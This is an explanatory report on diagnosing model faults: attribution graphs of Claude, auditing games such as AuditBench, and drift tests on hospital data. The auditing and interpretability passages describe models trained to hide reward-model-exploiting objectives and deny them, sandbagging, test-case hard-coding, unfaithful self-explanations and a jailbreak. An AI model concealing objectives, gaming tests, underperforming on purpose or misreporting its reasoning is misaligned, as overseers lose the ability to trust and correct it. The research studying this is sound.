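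Swapping the neurons for the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. On a small test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so easy cases don't inflate the figure.

For each prompt they study, the researchers then add an error node wherever the copy's values differ from the original's, to make up the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. These corrections force the copy's output to match the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

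With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the source feature is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target feature. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. A "say a capital" feature contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and an error node contributes 0.3. The total input to "say Austin" is 3.5, of which about 9% is unexplained. The contributions add up exactly for the same reason that gradient times input is exact for a linear model.

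A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so software removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. A researcher then groups features that play the same role, such as several that respond to "Texas" in different contexts, into a "supernode".

The finished graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

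### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" features drive "Texas" features, and the word "capital" drives "say a capital" features. Both routes lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use two-step reasoning and a memorised shortcut at the same time.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features in Claude itself:

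| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and Claude names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Claude gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

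The last test is the most convincing. The researchers took the "California" features from a prompt about Oakland and put them into the Dallas prompt. The model then gave the answer for California, even though the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". Editing the prompt's wording could not have separated the two steps in this way.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" has two main routes. One estimates the sum as "near 92". The other works out the last digit from the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the team asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

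Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to Claude learning the two skills in different ways. It learned to add in whatever way reduced its errors, and it learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text. An operator who asks a model why it made a mistake may therefore get a plausible account of how a person would have made it.

Tests on the features mostly agreed with the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such results.

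The written reasoning that many models now produce before an answer can mislead in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Claude can't compute that cosine, but they told it that a person had got 4 as the answer. The graph showed that Claude divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the team changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning arrived at the new one.

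An operator could run that last test without a graph by changing the hint and reading the reply. The graph is more useful for suggesting that the hint is what to change, though here the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find.

### Prompts the graphs could not explain

The researchers selected these examples from their successes. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

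Error nodes account for some of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Claude refused it. They couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The transcoder had probably been trained on little text like this. That is a problem for operators, who often want an explanation because an input was unusual.

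Other failures come from holding attention fixed. The graph then shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Claude answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how Claude determined which option was correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that this gap makes some graphs "essentially useless".

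Later work has begun to add explanations of attention to the graphs. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, lists a July 2025 method for doing this. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with readable attention parts developed by the OpenMOSS group.

The graphs also leave out features that stayed inactive, though operators often want to know about them. One prompt tricked Claude into spelling "bomb" from the initials of other words, and Claude began to give instructions before stopping. The graph could not show why the features for refusing had not become active sooner. The researchers had to look for those features separately, form a theory and test it.

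Even a clear graph may misrepresent the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers and much worse in later ones.

### Hours per prompt

Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Tests on the original model can take longer. Anthropic estimates in a summary of the two papers that the work takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a success rate of one in four means four to eight hours for each satisfying explanation. Each graph explains one output token, so someone has to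 decide which token of a long answer to investigate.

Lindsey and colleagues nevertheless estimate that reading a graph takes drastically less time than starting a research project from scratch. Without a graph, researchers have to guess how the model works and build a test for each guess, so the total time is the number of guesses multiplied by the time per test. They may make many wrong guesses if the mechanism is surprising, as with the two routes in addition. Training the transcoder takes a lot of work at the start, but the graphs then narrow the guesses for every prompt.

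The argument is plausible, but the estimate comes from the tool's developers, who did not time a second group working without it. The comparison is also with research, whereas an operator with a broken service can often undo the latest change in minutes without needing to know which features were active.

A company that rents a model can't make a graph, because it can't see the model's internal values. For models whose weights are public, Anthropic has released free software for making graphs, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

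### Teams searching for a hidden objective

An auditing game tests more directly whether access to a model's internals helps people find a fault. One group plants a behaviour in a model, and others who don't know what it is try to find it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known game. They trained a model on invented research about flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training. One invented flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit such flaws, including some it had not been directly trained to exploit, and further training penalised it for mentioning them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams looking for the hidden objective found it. The result shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool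 from the skill of the people using it.

Lindsey and colleagues later made attribution graphs of the same model. They found a feature for the invented research that was active in all 100 short chats, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. One of the model's odd habits was to add a rhyme about the poem it had just written. Suppressing the research feature and related ones cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The model's internals contained evidence of the objective, but Lindsey and colleagues knew the objective before they looked, so we can't infer from their success how quickly an uninformed team would have found it.

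Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which the models deliberately did badly on tests. Access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify these models, so finding some faults may require examining a model's internals.

### AuditBench

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human players with an AI agent, which they could run hundreds of times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to disclose it, which made 56 models.

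The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It could always chat with the target, and in most tests it had one extra tool as well. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran it 16 times for each model and tool:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
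| User sampling: the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the target has to start its answer with given words | 51.6% |
| Petri: records of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: a change to internal values, meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not examine the target's internals. Their advantage came from a second AI model that wrote varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same tools scored about 35%, no better than plain chat. The comparison somewhat favours the three tools, because the 25,000-token limit did not count the second model's work.

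Tools that read or change internal values raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that learned from example conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by three to four percentage points. Operators can't know in advance which of these groups a model with a real fault would resemble.

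Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one such model, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal values into readable features much as a transcoder does. The features referred to regulation and criticism of government, which gave the investigator topics to ask about. Text completion and prefilling with generated prompts were more effective, each succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

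A tool could also show investigators the right evidence without leading them to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The data scientist who saw the spike at age 38 and accepted it made a similar mistake. Other tools took up investigators' attention. Those who read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those who had only chat, and honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have.

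AuditBench is therefore good evidence that access to internals doesn't automatically help an investigator, but it is weaker evidence about attribution graphs, because none of its tools was an attribution graph. The autoencoder listed active features without showing how they were connected. The task also differed: the investigator had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas an operator diagnosing a fault usually already has a specific bad output from which to build a graph. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between finding evidence and using it may narrow as agents improve.

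One result they cite favours internal tools more clearly. Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent compare a model's internal values before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than prompt-based methods did. This comparison could help an operator whose model behaves oddly after an update, although the training in the study was narrow, and narrow training may leave unusually clear traces.

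### Language models that read the graphs

Labelling and grouping features takes up much of the time spent on a graph. By March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had tried automatic grouping and found no method good enough. Three later projects have made good progress on this step.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use fixed rules to name and group features. A language model writes a few variations of the original prompt, and the software records where each feature is active. A feature that always responds to "Texas" is named "Texas", while one that responds just before the word "capital" is named "say capital". For the Dallas prompt on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, this method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, while people had sorted only 21 features into five.

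Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by swapping features, much as Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California. Starting from each of the other 49 states, they tried to make the model answer "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features. Across all pairs of states, the method redirected the answer in 73% of swaps. It did less well on some other subjects, with 42% for the founders of companies and 19% for the first names of painters.

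In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give descriptions of the features to a language model, GPT-5 mini, and ask it to group them. This method found the middle step, such as "Texas", for 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Annotation costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one. Annotating 1,000 heavily pruned graphs therefore costs around \$50, while doing it by hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours at the usual one to two hours each.

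Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from sentences in Wikipedia. Another language model picked ten for people to review, and two of those were interesting. An operator could sort through many failures the same way, but only if the labels are precise enough. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that researchers already knew was there. The method also ignores where in the prompt and in the network each feature is active, which a human reader would use.

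*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process from tracing to written descriptions. It scores each description by how well a language model can use it to predict what activates a group of features, or how the group affects the output. On eight groups from the Dallas example, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's for what activates a group (0.77 against 0.78) and higher for its effects (0.81 against 0.65). However, the software kept the best of 20 attempts at each description, while the comparison used one expert's descriptions rather than the best from a panel.

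They then used the system on a real failure. A user tells Llama 3.1 8B that its advice has been "ridiculous", that five pills are left over and that there is no time to check which to take. The model sometimes recommends taking all five. Arora and colleagues ran the system on about 150 variations of this message, and it picked out two groups of features that mattered a great deal:

| Features | Harmful advice with no change | With the features off | With the features doubled |
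|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to "pills" and steer towards a safe reply | 28% | 88% | 20% |
| Respond to "ridiculous" | 28% | 12% | 90% |

The complaint about ridiculous advice thus seems to push the model towards the dangerous answer, while the mention of pills seems to push it away. This specific diagnosis suggests something to fix, and it is the closest that published work on these graphs has come to an operator's task. But the researchers already had the 150 variations and a measured rate of harmful replies for each. They did not record how long the diagnosis took or check whether a person could have reached it by comparing the wordings that failed with those that did not.

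## Drift tests in hospitals when COVID-19 arrived

Attribution maps and graphs explain one output at a time, so someone first has to pick an output worth explaining. A drift test compares hundreds or thousands of inputs at once, and a hospital can run one every day even when nobody suspects a problem. COVID-19 gave researchers a good opportunity to try these tests, because the mix of hospital patients changed abruptly at a known time in early 2020.

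### From X-rays to an alarm

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its recent chest X-rays still resemble the ones on which it tested a classifier. An embedding drift test has four steps:

1. Choose a reference set, such as 500 X-rays from the month of the test.
2. Pass the reference X-rays and 500 recent ones through an encoder, a network that turns each image into an embedding.
3. Compute a distance between the two sets of embeddings.
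4. Raise an alarm if the distance is above a threshold.

What counts as a change depends on the reference set. A test against a fixed set from July may raise an alarm in January just because winter brings more pneumonia. Moving the reference set forward every month makes such alarms less likely, but the test can then miss a change so slow that each month looks much like the one before.

The simplest distance is the centroid distance, which measures how far apart the average embeddings of the two sets are. It misses changes that cancel out in the average. Suppose each embedding is a single number and every reference X-ray has an embedding of 0. The hospital then buys two new X-ray machines, one producing images with embeddings of +1 and the other producing images with embeddings of −1. If each machine takes half the recent X-rays, the average is still 0, even though none of those X-rays has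 an embedding of 0.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, avoids this problem by comparing pairs of embeddings instead of averages. It needs a measure of similarity, called a kernel, and a common choice is

$$k(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/\sigma}$$

This equals 1 when two embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. With $x$ for reference embeddings, $y$ for recent ones and a bar for the average over pairs, the squared distance is

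$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

If nothing has changed, an old and a recent X-ray are on average as similar as two old ones, and the terms cancel. For the invented hospital, with $\sigma = 1$, the results are:

| Change | Similarity within reference set | Similarity within recent set | Similarity between sets | MMD² | Centroid distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
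| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All images move to +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1 |
| Half move to +1, half to −1 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0 |

With this kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so with enough data it will detect any change in the distribution of embeddings. It is slower to compute than the centroid distance because the number of image pairs grows with the square of the number of images.

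An MMD² of 0.77 means little by itself, since two random samples from the same month never match exactly. Operators often set the threshold with a permutation test. The software pools all 1,000 embeddings, splits them at random into two sets of 500, and recomputes the distance, perhaps 999 times. If 19 of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original distance, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. Operators usually raise an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05. A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large distance. It doesn't measure the size of the change, and with enough images even a trivial change will give a low p-value.

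### Comparing the classifier's outputs

The hospital's classifier already condenses each X-ray into a few numbers. Black-box shift detection runs the drift test on these outputs and needs no labels or access to the inside of the model.

The idea works best when the mix of diseases changes. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of everyone else. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 17% of all patients (8% plus 9%). If 30% have it, it flags 31% (24% plus 7%). A rise in the share of patients flagged therefore shows that pneumonia has become more common, before anyone has checked the diagnoses.

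This reasoning holds only if the classifier flags sick patients at a different rate from healthy ones and the disease looks the same as before. A new disease breaks the second condition. The share of patients flagged may still rise, but the operator can no longer convert it into a rate of pneumonia.

### What the encoder leaves out

A drift test can't detect a change that the encoder doesn't represent. An encoder may reduce an image of 50,000 pixels to 512 numbers, so many different images must have the same embedding. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is trivial to construct a change in the inputs that doesn't alter the embeddings, but they guess that such changes are very unlikely unless someone causes them on purpose.

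In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed changes of this kind for two chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier represents an image as an embedding of 1,024 numbers, which their monitor summarised in 64. When they shifted the embeddings in a direction the summary left out, the monitor raised no alarm in any of six tests.

They also moved the embeddings in ways that don't change the output of the classifier's final layer. If a final layer simply adds two numbers, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output the same. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in all six of these tests, while a monitor on the outputs raised none. The team then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, using blur, rotation, brightness and similar effects. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. An operator who monitors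 embeddings will be alerted to more changes, including some that cannot affect the model's outputs.

Replacing the encoder changes the embedding of every X-ray, so a comparison with the stored reference embeddings will indicate drift even if the patients and machines are the same. The operator can avoid this by passing the original reference X-rays through the new encoder, but only if the hospital kept the images. Black-box shift detection has the same problem after a classifier update.

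### Which tests worked best in 2019

Rabanser and colleagues carried out the comparison on which much of the later medical work draws. They took two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and altered them by adding noise, rotating images or removing some of one class. They then counted how often each method detected the change:

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
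|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs, each tested separately | 19% | 47% | 65% | 70% |
| Classifier outputs, MMD | 16% | 35% | 47% | 50% |
| Encoder with random weights, MMD | 20% | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 44% | 55% |
| New classifier trained to tell old images from recent ones | 1% | 21% | 42% | 51% |

The method in the top row takes one output at a time and finds the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the two sets (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test). Ten outputs give ten chances of a false alarm, so a p-value has to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05 to count as evidence of drift. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that this simple approach did as well overall as MMD. The result helps operators, who can add such a test to a classifier they already use.

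Detection also depended on the share of images that had changed. With 500 images, the best method found 82% of the changes that affected every image but 44% of those that affected one in ten.

Some of the alarms were correct but unimportant. The tests detected a difference between the original training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as random samples from one source. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which did not harm the classifier.

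To separate harmless changes from harmful ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell recent images from old ones. A person then labels the images that this classifier most confidently identifies as recent, and the operator checks the original model's accuracy on them. This required labels for between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the images in the sample. Someone still has to label those images correctly, which for X-rays means a radiologist.

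### Five years of chest X-rays in Ontario

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested these methods on a real change, the arrival of COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a group of three hospital sites in Mississauga, Ontario. They used a classifier for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and labelled the X-rays with software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports.

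They compared three drift detectors, all with MMD:

- The image detector used an encoder that reduced each X-ray to 512 numbers.
- The output detector used the classifier's 14 probabilities.
- The combined detector joined the two lists.

For the COVID-19 test, the researchers repeatedly drew 500 X-rays from one 30-day period and 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. The combined detector raised an alarm after COVID-19 arrived and another after the first wave ended, both with a delay. The second alarm is consistent with the use of a moving reference set, because by then the reference X-rays came from the pandemic and a return towards normal counted as drift.

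The design explains some of the delay. A 30-day sample that begins shortly before an outbreak contains many ordinary X-rays. The hospitals also saw fewer patients in early 2020, and Kore and colleagues lengthened any period with fewer than 500 X-rays until it had enough. A live monitor like this would get slower just as the hospital's situation was changing fastest. Their choice of test may also have made detection somewhat less sensitive. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, MMD on classifier outputs detected 47% of changes with 500 images, compared with 65% for separate tests, though those images were digits and small photographs, which are very different from X-rays.

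The classifier's average AUROC stayed about the same throughout the first wave, and Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for drift. They are right, but the result does not establish whether the drift mattered. The classifier's task was to find features such as pneumonia, which COVID-19 also causes, and it may have continued to do this well without having to recognise COVID-19 itself. An average over 14 findings can also hide a decline in one of them. Another possible explanation is that radiologists began to word their reports differently, and the software that produced labels from those reports may have made more mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that a drift test can detect a change that AUROC misses, but it does not show that the test detected a failure.

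Kore and colleagues see the alarm mainly as a reason to recheck the model. One of their scenarios shows why this could be useful even for a hospital that already checks the model against labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and that 90% of patients are men. The hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month and finds an accuracy of 90.8%. If 90% of patients are now women, the real accuracy drops to 81.2%, but the monthly check still gives 90.8% because it samples the same number of men and women as before. With a drift alarm, the hospital would know to change its sample.

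### How many X-rays a drift test needs

Kore and colleagues also created artificial changes by adding patients of one kind to the recent set. When they added men, the p-value of the combined detector never fell below 0.1 with 500 X-rays. With 4,000 it fell below 0.05, but only once the added men made up 40% of the set. If half of the original patients were men, men would then make up 70% of the set.

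The Ontario hospitals averaged about 130 usable X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 would take a month. A clinic with 20 a day would need more than six months. Testing smaller samples is faster but misses more drift, and Kore and colleagues found no general rule for choosing the sample size.

The detectors' sensitivity also depended heavily on the type of patient. The combined detector flagged a shift when extra patients aged 18 to 35 made up just 5% of the set, which would raise their share from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65 it took 30%, which would raise their share from 62% to about 73%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern. They first suspected that growth in a rare group is easier to detect, but the detectors were better at detecting extra inpatients, who were 57% of the total, than extra outpatients, who were 19%. So when a monitor raises no alarm, a hospital can't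 assume that it would have detected changes in every patient group equally well.

Detecting a bigger change takes fewer images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated two months at a hospital that takes 100 images a day. Its method detected a switch from one X-ray collection to another and a switch from adults' X-rays to children's, which hospital staff would probably notice without a monitor.

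### Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals

The University of Michigan's hospital had a more practical problem with drift in the same months. It used the widely adopted Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the model scores the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours from 0 to 100, and the hospital sent an alert at a score of 6.

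In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital switched the alerts off because nurses had reported far too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the numbers matched the nurses' impression. They counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and lined the hospitals up by the date of their first COVID-19 case:

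| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the week starting 21 days before the first case and the week starting 21 days after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many fairly healthy patients. Their absence raises the share of patients with an alert, but it can't raise the number of alerts. If none of the missing patients would have had an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, or 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from additional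 patients who crossed the threshold.

The number of alerts is a crude drift statistic computed from the model's outputs. It had clearly begun to rise across the 24 hospitals by the third week, so a daily chart might have shown the problem at about the time the nurses noticed it, but it would not have shown whether the model was wrong.

The published accounts disagree on whether the alerts were spurious. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call them spurious and write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, since a feverish patient was now much more likely to have a virus. Wong and colleagues are more cautious, because they did not measure the model's accuracy. They point out that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many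 alerts may have identified patients who were in danger. Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's committee for clinical AI at the time, co-wrote both papers.

The cautious version is better supported. But the committee could act without settling the question, because even a correct alert was of limited use if nurses had no time to respond or if it started a procedure designed for bacterial infections.

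### What hospital staff knew

Kore and colleagues write that the changes in the Ontario X-rays were obvious to radiologists. Cloudy patches in both lungs, which had been uncommon, suddenly became frequent, and patients with other diseases were staying away. The drift test reduced these changes to one p-value, and the researchers know of no reliable automatic way to find the cause of a drift.

In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson and colleagues collect changes that a statistic could easily misrepresent but someone on the staff could explain:

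| What happened | Effect on the data or the model |
|---|---|
| An intensive care unit changed its record-keeping software | The software recorded identical measurements differently, and a model that predicted deaths suddenly got worse |
| The US moved to a new set of diagnosis codes | One in six diagnostic categories became more or less common by over 20% at once |
| Medicare and Medicaid introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories | Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight |
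| Laboratories adopted a more sensitive blood test for heart damage | A positive result no longer pointed almost exclusively to a heart attack |
| Doctors drew on the skin around a mole before photographing it | A melanoma classifier's specificity, the share of harmless moles it cleared, changed by up to 40% |

The new diagnosis codes would set off a drift alarm even though the patients were the same. The new blood test is harder to detect, because it changed both what a result meant and how often it occurred. An operator who saw more positive results might look for a rise in heart attacks, but a cardiologist would know that the laboratory had changed its test.

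A routine software update may change the definition of a variable without any doctor or nurse noticing, but a statistical monitor on that variable could detect the change the same day. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians report predictions that clash with their own judgement, and that a committee monitor the data and keep track of new devices, software and codes. COVID-19 was unusually easy for staff to notice, whereas hospitals need drift tests most for changes that staff can't see. Neither the Ontario experiment nor the sepsis study tested drift detection on such a change in live use.

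### What the FDA has asked for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI models. So far it has dealt with drift mainly through questions and nonbinding advice. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked hospitals and manufacturers how they measure performance after a device goes into use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they respond when performance declines. The FDA noted that many AI devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It also said the request was neither guidance nor a proposal for new policy.

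Hospitals have reason to distinguish between data drift, concept drift and model drift. A test on incoming data can detect a new kind of patient, but it may not detect a change in what a fever indicates.

The FDA gave more detailed advice in a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025. It covers the whole life of a device, and each page is marked "Not for Implementation". Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that the draft covers monitoring after deployment because models may become less accurate over time. The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. That August, the FDA (2026) had again asked for views on monitoring, in a discussion paper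 on devices that use generative AI.

Manufacturers can already prepare for drift with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates to a device in advance. They then don't need a new application for each update, as long as the device stays safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that such a plan includes performance requirements for the updates. A plan could shorten the time between finding drift and retraining the model, but someone still has to find the drift. The FDA's final guidance on what to put in these plans, from August 2025, is also nonbinding.

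The FDA has begun to pay for monitoring of how AI devices perform in real use. On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026), a health care safety nonprofit, announced its contract to do this work. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help it develop a method, and that it advises buyers to agree in advance on how to spot a failing device and who has the authority to switch it off. Michigan had a committee with that authority in April 2020, but the committee depended on nurses to notice the problem.

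## Experiments on what a drift alarm says about a model's errors

The Ontario drift test raised an alarm while the classifier's AUROC stayed about the same. Other experiments separate drift from accuracy by controlling when the data changes and how much harm it does. They show that an alarm can go off when nothing has changed, or when the data has changed but the model works as well as before. A model can also get much worse without any alarm.

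### Alarms on unchanged data

Banks commonly monitor their credit models with the population stability index, or PSI. It sorts one feature, such as income, into bins and compares the share of recent records in each bin with the share in a reference set:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Here $q_j$ is the share of reference records in bin $j$, and $p_j$ is the share of recent records in that bin. If a bank's applicants used to split evenly between two income bins and now split 60/40, the PSI is 0.04. A 72/28 split gives 0.21.

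*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a PSI above 0.2 means a significant change. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace such thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring, which used 0.25. They object to using the same threshold regardless of batch size.

Smaller batches differ more from the reference set by chance. With $B$ bins and $n$ records, the average PSI on unchanged data is about $(B-1)/n$. With 10 bins and 50 records a day, that is 9/50, or 0.18, which is close to the alarm threshold.

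Potgieter and colleagues simulated drift alarms using the population stability index (PSI) with 10 bins and a threshold of 0.25. When the distribution had not changed, batches of 50 crossed the threshold 23.6% of the time, and batches of 100 less than 1% of the time. When it had changed moderately, with a true PSI of 0.1, batches of 50 crossed the threshold 54.6% of the time, but batches of 500 almost never did. PSI estimates were more accurate in the larger batches, and the true value was below the threshold, so many of the alarms in the small batches came from noise on top of the real change.

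Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested PSI and other detectors on US census records with 14 features. Each simulated day brought a random batch from the same data, so every alarm was false. The average number of days with an alarm, out of 30, was:

| Records per day | PSI above 0.2 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | MMD | Classifier trained to tell old from new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
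| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

If one feature above 0.2 is enough to raise an alarm, chance easily explains the result for batches of 50. A single feature with 10 equal bins would cross the threshold on about 35% of days, so at least one of 14 independent features would do so almost every day. But with 100 records, the same calculation predicts alarms on only about 22% of days, far fewer than Singh found. Rare categories may explain the difference. Small batches often miss a rare category altogether, which leaves its bin empty. PSI then becomes infinite, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Software that replaces the zero with a tiny number still produces a large PSI.

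Statistical tests also produce false alarms when an operator runs many of them. A test at the 5% level stays quiet on 95% of unchanged days. If 14 features get independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} = 0.51$$

An operator would therefore get a false alarm on about 15 days out of 30. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, the stricter threshold that Rabanser and colleagues used for their ten outputs. With 14 features, a feature triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.0036. This brings the daily chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, or one or two a month. But a real change in one feature then has to be larger for the test to detect it.

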